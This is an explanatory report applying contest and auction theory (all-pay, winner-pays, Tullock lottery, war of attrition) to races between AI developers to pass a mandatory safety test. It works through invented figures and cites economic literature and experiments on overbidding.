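# Who pays for safety testing in an AI race: all-pay and winner-pays models compared

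## A safety test as the gate to a market

A safety-testing race is a contest between companies that want to sell a new AI system. No company may sell its system until the system passes a safety test, and the first company to pass earns much more than the others. Passing takes time, specialist staff and computing power. Economists have studied similar contests for half a century, mostly to understand patents, government licences and lobbying. They ask how much the competitors will spend and how much of that spending benefits anyone. The answers depend partly on whether a company that loses the race must still pay for its tests or owes nothing.

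*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) describes several kinds of safety test. In red-teaming, testers act as malicious users. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a dangerous task, such as building a bomb, when they have the system's help. Automated benchmarks use software to check for particular risks. Wilson argues that the US Congress could require such tests for the most powerful models and allow release only if a model passes or its developer adds suitable safeguards. The strictest version of this idea has a pass mark, a fixed safety standard that a system must meet before its developer may sell it.

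The first developer to pass the test may not get the whole market. The prize, written V, is therefore the extra profit a developer gains from being first to pass, compared with not being first. Suppose the first developer can expect a profit of $1,500 million and the second $500 million, before subtracting what either pays for tests. V is then $1,000 million. This report uses that prize throughout, along with a price of $100 million for a test that has a fixed price. All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of a real market or a real test.

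The all-pay and winner-pays rules are the two ends of a range of ways to assign testing costs. Under the all-pay rule, every developer pays for its own testing, whether it wins or loses, while under the winner-pays rule, a developer pays only if it wins the prize.

Lagerlöf (2017), in *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests*, illustrates the difference with cities that bid for the Olympic Games. A city spends money up front to persuade the members of the Olympic committee, which is a sunk cost because a losing city cannot recover it. The city may also promise new stadiums, which are a conditional cost because it has to build them only if it gets the Games. A developer in a testing race could face both kinds of cost, such as wages for the people who ran the tests and a fee to an outside evaluator that falls due only at launch. Siegel (2010), in *Asymmetric contests with conditional investments*,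 analyses contests in which a fraction of each competitor's outlay is sunk and only winners pay the rest.

For the same prize and the same developers, it is not obvious which rule leads to more spending or which leads to more waste. Under the all-pay rule, every developer pays, including the losers. Under the winner-pays rule, only the winner pays, but a developer that will owe nothing if it loses can afford to promise a large payment if it wins. That single payment may be as large as several smaller ones combined.

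### Two developers in numbers

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. The participants are called players, and here they are two developers. A strategy is a player's plan of action. For simplicity, each developer has only two strategies, taking the test or staying out.

Suppose both developers take the $100 million test, each has an even chance of being first, and the all-pay rule holds. Each then ends up either $900 million ahead or $100 million behind. Its expected payoff, the average of these results weighted by their probabilities, is half of $900 million minus half of $100 million, or $400 million. Multiplying the prize by the chance of winning and subtracting the cost, pV − c, gives the same figure. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) uses this formula for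 contests in general. Under the winner-pays rule, a developer pays for the test only if it wins, so its expected payoff rises to p(V − c), or $450 million.

The table shows a developer's expected payoff under the all-pay rule, in millions of dollars, for the standard test and for a much more expensive one at a hypothetical price of $600 million.

| The developer's choice | Rival takes the test | Rival stays out |
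|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 million test | 400 | 900 |
| Take the $600 million test | −100 | 400 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. When the test costs $100 million, the only equilibrium is for both developers to take it, because each does better by testing than by staying out, whatever its rival does. An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the players as a group. Here the two developers expect to make $800 million in total, but they would make $900 million if only one of them tested.

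When the test costs $600 million, a developer should test if its rival is sure to stay out, and stay out if its rival is sure to test. This gives two equilibria in which one developer tests and the other does not, but nothing in the situation determines which one tests. In a third equilibrium, each developer uses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, and tests with probability 0.8. A developer that tests then has an 80 percent chance of an expected loss of $100 million and a 20 percent chance of a $400 million gain, for an expected value of zero. Staying out also yields zero, so neither developer has a reason to change its probability of testing.

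"Tests with probability 0.8" can describe what a rival may reasonably believe about a company that has made up its mind, so the company need not be leaving a $600 million decision to chance. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Amann and Leininger, 1996) studies contests in which each player knows what the prize is worth to itself but is uncertain what it is worth to the other. Each player makes a definite choice, which looks random only from outside. As this uncertainty shrinks, the distribution of choices that a rival faces approaches the one in the mixed equilibrium.

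### What an auction has in common with a race

Real developers choose how much to spend as well as whether to enter, and auction theory is the standard tool for modeling that choice. The developers are the bidders, each one's spending on testing is its bid, and first place in the market is the prize. A developer setting its testing budget is in much the same position as a bidder who must guess what the others will do.

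The winner-pays and all-pay models each correspond to a kind of auction. In an ordinary auction, only the highest bidder pays. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder still gets the object, but everyone pays. Amann and Leininger describe the ordinary auction as a conditional commitment of resources and the all-pay auction as an unconditional one, and they list patent races, lobbying and arms races among the subjects economists have modelled as all-pay auctions. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the all-pay auction to AI. A developer's bid is the amount it spends to make its model more compliant, the regulator bars any model below a threshold, and developers whose models are more compliant than their peers' earn an extra reward. An AI race differs from this proposal because it rewards the faster developer rather than the one with the safer model.

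The highest bid wins an auction, but a developer can outspend everyone in a race and still come second because a test turned up a fault at the wrong moment. Theorists model this with a contest success function, a formula that converts everyone's spending into each developer's chance of winning. A race is decisive if the biggest spender is certain to win, and noisy otherwise.

A more serious difference is where the money goes. Suppose a government auctioned the right to sell first and the winner paid $400 million. The money would move from the winner to the treasury without anyone doing any work for it, which economists call a transfer. Now suppose the developer spends the $400 million on tests instead. The money still goes to other people, as wages or payment for computing, but society loses the other work that those people and machines could have done in the meantime. Whether that loss is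 worthwhile depends on what the tests achieve.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, used the same distinction to argue for changing how the United States gave out television licences. Applicants had to convince a federal commission in formal hearings that they would serve the public best, and all of them paid for the attempt. An auction would have replaced that real expense with a transfer. Posner thought some transfers could still do harm, because although a bribe is a transfer, the prospect of bribes leads people to compete for the posts in which officials receive them.

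So the same spending can be a loss or a gain, depending on who gets what from it. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, note that research on lobbying aims to keep contestants' effort low, while research on contest design often aims to raise it because the organiser benefits. Safety testing doesn't fully fit either approach, because nobody collects the spending as revenue, but some of it may buy a safer system.

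### Burning up the prize

The worry that competitors can use up the value of what they compete for goes back to Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). Until then, economists had found that monopolies did surprisingly little harm. A well-known 1954 estimate for the United States put it at 0.1 percent of national output. Such estimates counted the sales lost to high prices as harm, but treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from its customers. Tullock argued that firms will spend real resources to get a monopoly worth having, and that those resources should count as part of the harm.

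Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently in 1974 and called it "rent seeking". A rent is roughly an income above what is needed to draw someone into a line of work. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* includes an example close to a testing race. Where a government hands out import licences in proportion to the size of firms' factories, a firm may enlarge a factory that is already partly idle, just to get a bigger share of a fixed number of licences.

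In Posner's example, ten firms with equal chances compete for a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000 on the attempt. The winner makes a large profit, but together the firms spend $1 million, the full value of the monopoly. At a thousand times the scale, ten developers each pay $100 million for a test, and one of them wins $1 billion. Posner got this result by assuming that anyone may compete and that competition drives the expected profit to zero. Tullock thought the result was too strong, since actual spending often seems to fall well short of the prize. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, also finds a shortfall more plausible in the real world.

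It is easy to mistake the value of a prize for the amount wasted in competing for it. Krueger put the value of rents at 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and the value of import licences in Turkey in 1968 at about 15 percent of national output. These figures measure what there was to compete for, though Tollison cites them as amounts wasted. David Henderson's entry on rent seeking at Econlib, an online economics library, notes that Krueger did not estimate how much of that value the competition used up.

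Four measures help describe spending in the race. Total spending is the expected sum of what all developers spend. Losers' spending is the part of that total spent by developers that do not win. The dissipation rate is total spending divided by the prize. Waste is spending that neither makes a deployed system safer nor produces knowledge that anyone uses.

If two developers each pay $100 million for the test under the all-pay rule, total spending is $200 million, losers' spending is $100 million, and the dissipation rate is 0.2. These figures do not determine how much money is wasted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $90 million of the winner's money finds and repairs faults in the system it later sells, while $10 million needlessly repeats checks. Suppose also that $60 million of the loser's money duplicates the winner's experiments, while $40 million uncovers a weakness common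 to many AI systems. If the loser publishes that finding and others use it, waste is $70 million, which is less than losers' spending. If the loser keeps the finding secret, waste is $110 million, which is more than losers' spending.

Tullock was also troubled by this kind of duplication. A chapter in his *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005) imagines three companies competing for a patent worth $1 million. One spends $1 million and gets it, while the other two spend $800,000 each and get nothing. Because they work in secret, such companies will run many of the same experiments and tests. Tullock still declined to call this rent seeking, and he doubted that it was obviously true waste, because there may be no better arrangement that people could run in practice. A testing race deserves the same caution because a developer in one is also bringing out a new product, whereas lobbying for a privilege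 adds nothing to what a society can make.

In Tullock's example the dissipation rate is 2.6. Companies that foresaw this would not all have entered, and Tullock suggests that they would wait until the research became cheaper. Cornes and Hartley explain why, in general, spending on that scale cannot be the expected outcome. Any contestant can spend nothing and receive nothing, so in equilibrium no contestant's expected payoff is below zero. The sum of their expected payoffs is therefore not below zero either, which means that their total spending cannot exceed the prize on average. It can still exceed the prize in a single race. When two developers each take the $600 million test with probability 0.8, they both take it 64 percent of the time and together spend $1,200 million on a prize of $1,000 million. Their average spending is $960 million, because in the other races only one of them tests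 or neither does.

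## When every developer pays

A developer that can choose its testing budget may pay for more staff and computing power to finish sooner. Suppose two developers compete for the $1,000 million prize in a decisive race under the all-pay rule, and each sets its budget without knowing the other's. Game theorists have solved this race exactly.

### Why no fixed budget is stable

Suppose both developers plan to spend $400 million. Each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to make $100 million. If one raises its budget to $401 million, it is sure to win and makes $599 million. Its rival can reply with $402 million, and they can keep outbidding each other until their budgets approach $1,000 million. The winner then makes almost nothing, and a developer that expects to lose would rather spend nothing. But if one developer spends nothing, the other needs only a token budget to win, and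 the first could beat that by spending slightly more.

Whatever the two budgets are, at least one developer would gain by changing its own. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, so neither developer can predict the other's budget. If F(x) is the probability that the rival spends less than x, a developer that spends x wins with probability F(x) and has an expected profit of V × F(x) − x. It will vary its budget only if every amount it might choose has the same expected profit. The lowest of these amounts always loses, so it must be zero, because spending more would only add to the loss. Spending zero yields zero profit, so every other amount must also yield zero on average. Therefore V × F(x) − x = 0, or F(x) = x/V.

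With a prize of $1,000 million, each developer's budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1,000 million. A developer that spends $300 million beats its rival 30 percent of the time, so it expects to win $300 million, the same amount it spent. Each developer spends $500 million on average, so the two together spend an average of $1,000 million, the whole prize.

The same steps work for any number of developers, n. A developer that spends x outspends all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)^(n−1), so the solution becomes F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). Small budgets become more common as the number of developers grows. The chance that a given developer spends less than $100 million is 10 percent with two developers, 32 percent with three and 56 percent with five. Total spending is still V on average, because each developer has expected winnings of V/n and, since it makes no profit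 on average, spends the same amount.

With three or more developers there are other equilibria, including one in which two compete and the rest stay out. Expected total spending is the same in all of them. *All-pay auctions* (Gneezy and Smorodinsky, 2006) takes this result from a 1996 analysis by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries. Spending in any single race can be very different from the expected total. Half the time, two developers together spend more than the prize is worth, and occasionally they spend nearly twice its value.

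The developer with the biggest budget wins a decisive race, so the winner pays more than an average share. When two budgets are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1,000 million, the larger averages $667 million and the smaller $333 million. With n developers competing for a prize V, the biggest budget is below x only if all n budgets are, which has probability (x/V)^(n/(n−1)). The biggest budget therefore averages V × n/(2n − 1), and the losers together pay the remaining (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of the prize. For a $1,000 million prize, the losers' total averages $400 million with three developers and $474 million with ten. It approaches $500 million as the field grows but stays below it, so the winner pays more than half of the money on average.

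### When one developer is ahead

Developers rarely have the same amount to gain. Suppose first place is worth $1,000 million to a stronger developer, which already has customers waiting, and $600 million to a weaker one. The weaker developer will never spend more than $600 million, so the stronger one could spend just over that, win for certain and keep $400 million. In equilibrium it doesn't always spend that much, because the weaker developer would then stay out and a much smaller budget would be enough to win. The stronger developer's expected profit is still $400 million, and the weaker developer's is zero.

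The same reasoning gives the budgets, except that each developer's behaviour now depends on the other's prize. The weaker developer is willing to vary its budget only if 600 × F(x) − x = 0, where F(x) is the probability that the stronger developer spends at most x million dollars. The stronger developer's budget is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $600 million, and it averages $300 million. The stronger developer is willing to vary its own budget only if 1,000 × F(x) − x = 400, where F now describes the weaker developer's spending. Setting x to zero gives F(0) = 0.4, so the weaker developer stays out 40 percent of the time. Otherwise it spends anything up to $600 million, and its average budget, including the times it stays out, is $180 million.

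Total spending is $480 million, less than half of what it was when both prizes were $1,000 million. Losers' spending falls by an even larger proportion, from $333 million to $120 million, because the weaker developer often loses and often spends nothing.

Oddly, a bigger prize can reduce spending. If first place were worth $600 million to both developers, they would spend $600 million between them. Raising the stronger developer's prize to $1,000 million reduces the total by $120 million. Mealem and Nitzan give the general formulas, citing Hillman and Riley (1989). If v₁ is the larger prize and v₂ the smaller, the stronger contestant spends v₂/2 on average and the weaker one v₂²/(2v₁). With a prize of $3,000 million, the stronger developer in the example would still spend an average of $300 million, but the weaker one would spend an average of only $60 million.

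A clear lead thus discourages the developer that is behind, which lets the leader spend less. Someone who wanted more spending, such as a regulator, could handicap the leader. If each dollar from the weaker developer counted as $1.67, the two would be evenly matched again, and total spending would rise to $800 million by Mealem and Nitzan's formula.

The advantage may also lie in costs. Suppose both developers value first place at $1,000 million, but one can do the same testing for 60 percent of what the other pays. The developer with lower costs expects a profit of $400 million, and total spending is $600 million. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, gives a general rule based on each contestant's "reach", the best performance it could afford if it were certain to win. In a contest for one prize, only the contestant with the highest reach expects a profit, which equals what it would have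 left after matching the second-highest reach. In the example this is $1,000 million minus $600 million. The rule holds for almost any difference in costs, and the profit stays the same even if losers bear only part of their spending, as long as they bear some.

A third developer that valued first place at $500 million would stay out of a race between developers that valued it at $1,000 million and $600 million, so its presence would change nothing. A third developer may invest, however, when one developer has the advantage early on and another has it later. Siegel gives an example in which a firm with a good start but high costs for going further joins two others. All three invest, but total spending is the same as it would be without the newcomer.

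A large enough head start can end the competition. In another of Siegel's examples, one firm begins so far ahead that catching up would cost its rivals more than the prize is worth, and in equilibrium nobody invests anything. In a testing race, the leader would still have to pay for the test itself, but it would have no reason to pay extra for speed.

### When the biggest budget can lose

The simplest noisy race uses a formula that Tullock published in 1980. It works like a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket, so a developer that does 60 percent of the spending has a 60 percent chance of winning. If one developer spends x and its rival spends y, the first expects to make V × x/(x + y) − x.

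An extra dollar raises that developer's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The developer gains by spending more until V × y/(x + y)² falls to 1, after which each extra dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. When the budgets are equal, the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each developer spends a quarter of the prize, or $250 million. Unlike in the decisive race, these fixed budgets are stable. If one developer added $10 million, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 51 percent, a gain worth $9.8 million, which is less than the added spending.

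Two developers therefore spend $500 million in total, half the prize, and each expects a profit of $250 million. With n developers, each spends V(n − 1)/n² and the total is V(n − 1)/n. The table compares the two kinds of race for a prize of $1,000 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Developers | Decisive race: total spending | Decisive race: losers' spending | Noisy race: total spending | Noisy race: losers' spending |
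|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 333 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 667 | 444 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 444 | 800 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 474 | 900 | 810 |

Luck always lowers total spending here, but with three or more developers it raises losers' spending. In the lottery every developer has the same budget, so with ten developers the nine losers pay nine tenths of the total. In a decisive race, most of the ten would spend very little, and the winner would be the one that spent a lot. Anyone worried mainly about duplicated work by losing developers might therefore prefer the decisive race, even though it uses more money.

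The lottery is one case of Tullock's general formula, which raises each developer's budget to a power before comparing them. At a power of 1, as in the lottery, a developer that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of two to one. At a power of 2, its odds are four to one. Two equal developers together spend half the prize's value at a power of 1 and all of it at a power of 2, the same as in the decisive race. A race can therefore consume the entire prize even if the biggest spender isn't certain to win, as long as money improves the odds fairly steeply. Nobody has estimated that steepness for safety testing, and a wrong guess could change the estimate of total spending in a two-developer race by a factor of two.

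Luck can even increase total spending when the prizes are unequal enough. Total spending in the lottery is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which gives $375 million for prizes of $1,000 million and $600 million, compared with $480 million in the decisive race. If the weaker developer's prize is only $300 million, the lottery total is higher, at $231 million compared with $195 million. Mealem and Nitzan cite a 2002 result by Fang that the lottery produces more spending once one prize is more than about 2.4 times the other. A developer that is far behind has little hope in a decisive race, but in a lottery it always has some chance, so it keeps spending and the leader has to respond.

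### What people spend in experiments

These results assume that developers calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Gneezy and Smorodinsky tested the decisive race on 120 economics students, in groups of four, eight or twelve. In each of ten rounds, the highest bidder won 100 points, worth about $1.35, and everyone paid what they had bid. After each round, an assistant read out all the bids and wrote them on a blackboard so the students could learn from earlier rounds.

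The students bid far more than they would in equilibrium. Total bids would then exceed the prize in about half of the rounds, but they did so in 141 of 150. In the first round, groups of four bid an average total of 250 points and groups of twelve bid 490. By the last round those totals had fallen to 205 and 240, still more than twice the prize. Of the 120 students, 102 lost money and only four made any, with the highest gain being 19 points. Gneezy and Smorodinsky report a similar ratio from an earlier experiment by Davis and Reilly, in which four bidders together paid 470 cents for a prize of 200 cents.

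In groups of eight, half of the students' last-round bids were close to zero, as in equilibrium, and the match was nearly as good in groups of twelve. The excess bidding came from the students who competed. In groups of four, the winning bid averaged 91 points over the ten rounds, whereas the equilibrium formula gives 57. In eight rounds the winner bid more than 100 and so lost money despite winning.

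Gneezy and Smorodinsky calculate that a taste for gambling could explain such bids only if it were implausibly strong. They also consider a model in which people make random mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more money it would lose them. This model fits the early rounds if the mistakes are large enough, but it also implies that bigger groups should keep spending more than smaller ones. By the last round they no longer did, and only three to five people were still bidding seriously, whatever the size of the group.

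Overspending seems much weaker with few competitors. When first-year students at the University of St. Gallen bid in pairs for a prize of 100, they offered 42 on average, below the equilibrium of 50. In groups of three, they offered 37 on average, above the equilibrium of 33. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the formula for total spending may be roughly right for a race between two or three developers.

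The individual bids, however, looked different from the equilibrium. In a pair, every amount between 0 and 100 should be equally common, but the students' bids bunched near the two ends. Random mistakes would spread bids out and cannot easily produce a second peak near 100. Prospect theory offers a better explanation. Developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, it holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they stand to lose. Someone with those preferences may bid almost nothing and hope to be lucky, or bid nearly the full value of the prize and risk a large loss. People may also enjoy winning, which would make the prize worth more to them than the money.

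It is hard to say how much of this carries over to companies. A developer with $1,000 million at stake has better advice than an undergraduate with a dollar at stake, but it gets less practice. The groups of twelve halved their spending over ten rounds that took about half an hour, and few companies will run ten races in which they can see every rival's budget afterwards. If executives enjoy winning, as the students may have, experience would not necessarily change that.

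### The AI race as an all-pay contest

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, has compared competition in AI to an all-pay auction. Dafoe argued that competitors use up resources to win a prize even when the danger falls only on themselves, and that they use up more when the prize is more valuable. Whatever improves one developer's chances worsens another's, so together they put more into winning than is good for society. Dafoe expects the pressure to be greatest between close rivals whose investment reliably produces progress, and weak when one is far ahead or the outcome is mostly luck. The sums above support this for two developers, who spend $1,000 million when evenly matched, $480 million when one has the larger prize and $500 million in a lottery.

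In Dafoe's comparison, though, safety is one of the things a developer gives up to win. A pass mark changes this, because a developer must then achieve a certain amount of safety before it can win at all. Developers may respond by testing more or by rushing the tests, depending on how the pass mark works, and the all-pay auction alone is not enough to predict which.

Dafoe treats the all-pay auction as equivalent to a war of attrition, in which contestants keep paying until all but one give up. The two are similar, but Kang and Unwin (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits*, point out that the winner of a war of attrition pays only the second-highest bid, since it can stop as soon as its last rival does. For two equal developers, the expected total is still the whole prize, but the winner and loser pay the same amount, so the loser's expected spending is $500 million rather than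 the $333 million in an all-pay auction.

A war of attrition also allows developers to watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm earns more when it is ahead, but the leading firm also creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, they may continue forever, which makes disaster certain. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, bidders choose without seeing each other's bids, and each bid costs only the bidder who makes it.

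In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) take the all-pay comparison more literally. In their model, several teams pay to develop a system as capable as a human at every kind of problem, and only one can win. Their formula resembles Tullock's lottery but adds a term for the difficulty of the research, so every team may fail. They conclude that only the most competitive team will take part, or several if they are exactly tied, and take this as a sign that the field will stay small.

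That conclusion depends on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team tries to maximise its chance of winning and accepts any budget on which it expects to break even. For example, suppose a team working alone for a prize of $1,000 million has a chance of success of x/(100 + x) when it spends x million dollars, where 100 is an invented figure for the difficulty. It would spend $900 million, which gives it a 90 percent chance of success and no expected profit. If it wanted to maximise profit instead, it would spend about $216 million and have a 68 percent chance of success. Naudé and Dimitri show that a weaker team could then find it worthwhile to enter, in this example if it could break even on a budget of more than $216 million.

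## When only the winner pays, and which rule costs more

Under the winner-pays rule, a developer competes by promising to spend a certain amount if it wins, rather than by spending money beforehand. This amount is its pledge.

Promises like this are common in other kinds of competition. *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests* (Shunda, 2010) mentions countries that bid to host the World Cup, states that offer tax incentives to film studios, and firms that try to hire the same worker. A state that fails to attract a film gives up no tax revenue, and a firm whose offer the worker turns down pays no salary.

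A testing race could work similarly. Suppose an outside evaluator can test only one system at a time and starts with the developer that promises the largest fee. The developer owes the fee only if its system is first on the market. A larger promise improves a developer's chance of being first but costs it nothing if it loses.

### From lawyers' fees to contests

*In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd 1996, final version 2000) is an early model of this kind, about lawsuits in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it invests compared with the other. Both sides prefer a rule that forces them to hire lawyers, even though they cannot observe how hard a lawyer works. Lagerlöf classes this as a winner-pays contest because a client owes the fee only after winning, and notes that compulsory lawyers help both sides by reducing what they spend.

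A lawyer who is paid only for winning still does the work on lost cases. This arrangement moves the cost of those cases from clients to lawyers, who need to charge enough in the cases they win to cover it. A safety evaluator that tested every developer's system but charged only the winner would be in the same position. The losing developers would pay nothing, but the evaluator's staff would still have spent months on their systems. The winner-pays rule avoids the work of testing the losers' systems only if nobody starts testing until the winner is known.

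*Winner-pay contests* (Yates 2011) gives a general model of a noisy race in which only the winner pays. Under weak assumptions about how bids translate into chances of winning, there is exactly one equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed bid. *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments* (Siegel 2008), an early version of *Asymmetric contests with conditional investments*, models a decisive race and varies the sunk fraction, the share of its cost that a contestant bears even if it loses. Lagerlöf lets contestants choose how much to spend beforehand and how much to promise to pay if they win.

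### The totals compared

Neither rule always leads to more spending. The table shows expected spending in seven races, in millions of dollars. Each race has two developers, except the one in the last row. Losers spend nothing under the winner-pays rule.

| Race | All-pay: total spending | All-pay: losers' spending | Winner-pays: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, both prizes 1,000 | 1,000 | 333 | 1,000 |
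| Decisive, prizes of 1,000 and 600 | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Decisive, both prizes 1,000, one developer has 40 percent lower costs | 600 | 160 | 600 |
| Decisive, each prize private and between 0 and 1,000 | 333 | 83 | 333 |
| Lottery, both prizes 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 333 |
| Lottery, prizes of 1,000 and 600 | 375 | 176 | 264 |
| Lottery, ten developers with prizes of 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 474 |

In these examples, the all-pay rule costs more whenever luck helps decide the winner. The winner-pays rule costs more in only one race, where luck plays no part and everyone knows first place is worth more to one developer than to the other.

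### When the biggest pledge always wins

When only the winner pays, two developers that each have a prize of $1,000 million still keep outbidding each other, as they do under the all-pay rule, but the bidding settles. A developer that expects to lose has no reason to withdraw, because a losing pledge costs nothing. Both end up pledging $1,000 million, since a higher pledge would bring a loss and a lower one would never win.

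Total spending therefore equals the whole prize under both rules, but under the all-pay rule this is only an average. Under the winner-pays rule, the winner pays the full $1,000 million every time.

If winning is worth $1,000 million to the stronger developer and $600 million to the weaker one, the weaker developer can sensibly pledge at most $600 million. The stronger developer pledges the same amount, wins and makes a profit of $400 million. Total spending is $600 million, compared with $480 million under the all-pay rule, but each developer expects the same profit in both cases, in line with Siegel's general rule.

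Total spending can differ between the two rules even though expected profits do not. On average, spending equals the value of first place to the winner minus both developers' expected profits. Under the all-pay rule, the stronger developer wins 70 percent of the time, so first place is worth an average of $880 million to the winner. Subtracting the $400 million in expected profits leaves $480 million in spending. Under the winner-pays rule, the stronger developer always wins, so first place is worth $1 billion to the winner, and the same subtraction leaves $600 million.

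The two developers together are no better off under the all-pay rule, even though they spend less. The weaker developer wins 30 percent of the time, and first place is worth $400 million less to it than to its rival. The average loss is $120 million, exactly the amount they save on spending.

Siegel's formulas also cover the cases in between. The next table shows what happens with these two developers as the sunk fraction falls.

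| Sunk fraction | Stronger developer's chance of winning | Total spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | 480 |
| 0.5 | 73 percent | 493 |
| 0.1 | 84 percent | 537 |
| 0.01 | 96 percent | 583 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 100 percent | Close to 600 |

The stronger developer wins more often when less of a losing bid is sunk, because failure then costs the weaker developer less. Suppose the weaker developer bids $300 million for a prize worth $600 million to it, so winning gains it $300 million. If the whole bid is sunk, it loses $300 million when it fails and must win half the time to break even. If only a tenth is sunk, it loses $30 million when it fails and needs to win only one time in eleven. In equilibrium the weaker developer makes no profit on average, so the stronger developer must bid more than $300 million ten times out of eleven, instead of half the time.

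Most of the change in total spending comes when the sunk fraction is already small. Making half of the cost conditional on winning raises total spending by only $13 million, so a race in which most testing costs are sunk behaves much like a pure all-pay race.

If first place is worth the same to both developers, total spending is the same whatever fraction of it is sunk, but the loser spends less as that fraction falls. When first place is worth $1,000 million to each, the loser spends $333 million if everything is sunk, $227 million if half is, and $73 million if a tenth is.

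The winner-pays rule is therefore more expensive when a developer is ahead because it has more customers waiting, but not when it is ahead because its testing is cheaper. If both prizes are $1,000 million and the stronger developer's only advantage is 40 percent lower costs, total spending is $600 million for any sunk fraction, because first place is worth the same to both developers.

The figure of $600 million for a pure winner-pays race requires one more assumption. A developer that is certain to lose can pledge any amount without risk. If both developers pledged $800 million and the stronger one won every tie, neither could do better by changing its pledge, and total spending would be $800 million. But the weaker developer would lose $200 million if it won by accident. Siegel avoids such cases by letting the sunk fraction shrink towards zero. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete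 Information All-Pay Auctions*, rules them out by requiring that a bidder's choice still make sense if its rival occasionally makes a mistake. Both approaches give $600 million.

Vartiainen also compares these auctions with the war of attrition, in which the winner can stop when its last rival does. With prizes of $1,000 million and $600 million, Vartiainen's formula gives total spending of $750 million, more than in either of the other races, and neither developer makes a profit on average. The winner-pays total therefore lies between the totals for the two rules under which everyone pays. Which of those two rules is the right comparison depends partly on whether developers can see when a rival has stopped.

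### When each developer knows only its own prize

A developer may know what first place is worth to itself but not to a rival. Suppose first place is worth between zero and $1 billion to each of two developers, with every value in that range equally likely and the two values independent.

Under the winner-pays rule, each developer pledges half of its prize in equilibrium. If the rival does this, its pledge is equally likely to be anywhere up to $500 million. A developer with a prize of v million dollars that pledges b million then wins with probability b/500, so its expected profit is (v − b) × b/500 million dollars, which is largest when b is v/2. With a prize of $600 million, it pledges $300 million and wins 60 percent of the time, so it spends $180 million on average.

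Under the all-pay rule, a developer with a prize of $v million spends $v²/2,000 million. If its rival follows the same formula, the developer can win with any probability q by spending $500q² million, which is what a developer with a prize of $1,000q million would spend. Its expected profit is $(qv − 500q²) million, which is largest when q is v/1,000. A developer with a prize of $600 million again wins 60 percent of the time, and it spends $180 million whether it wins or not.

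The match holds for every possible prize, so the average totals are the same too. The larger of the two prizes averages $667 million, and under the winner-pays rule its owner pays half of that, or $333 million on average. Under the all-pay rule, the winner spends an average of $250 million and the loser $83 million, which also adds up to $333 million.

This is an example of revenue equivalence, which William Vickrey described in 1961 and Roger Myerson generalised in 1981. If a developer's prize rises by a dollar, the developer can keep its bid the same and gain a dollar whenever it wins, so its expected profit grows at a rate equal to its chance of winning. If two rules give a developer the same chance of winning for every possible prize, and it would make nothing under either if its prize were worthless, the developer's expected profit and expected spending are the same under both.

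In the race with known prizes of $1,000 million and $600 million, this reasoning fails because the two rules don't give each developer the same chance of winning. It can also fail with private prizes if everyone knows that one developer probably has the larger prize, because the two rules may again pick different winners. Developers' estimates of a new market are also unlikely to be independent, since they see the same forecasts and talk to the same customers. Auction theorists have identified conditions under which linked estimates make total spending higher under the all-pay rule than under the winner-pays rule.

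### When the biggest pledge can lose

In the lottery, n equal developers together spend V(n − 1)/n under the all-pay rule. Under the winner-pays rule, a developer that pledges x while its rivals pledge a total of y expects to make (V − x) × x/(x + y). An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², as it does under the all-pay rule, but winning is worth only V − x because the winner must then spend what it pledged. The extra dollar also costs less on average, because the developer pays it only if it wins, with probability x/(x + y).

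When all n developers pledge the same amount x, pledging slightly more raises a developer's chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x) per unit pledged, and each developer has a 1/n chance of having to pay. The developers have no reason to change their pledges when (V − x)(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1/n, which gives x = V(n − 1)/(2n − 1). Only the winner pays, so x is also the total amount paid.

Under the winner-pays rule, two developers competing for a prize of $1,000 million each pledge $333 million, more than the $250 million each would spend under the all-pay rule. Total spending is lower, at $333 million instead of $500 million, because only one developer pays. As the number of developers grows, total spending approaches half the prize under the winner-pays rule and the full prize under the all-pay rule.

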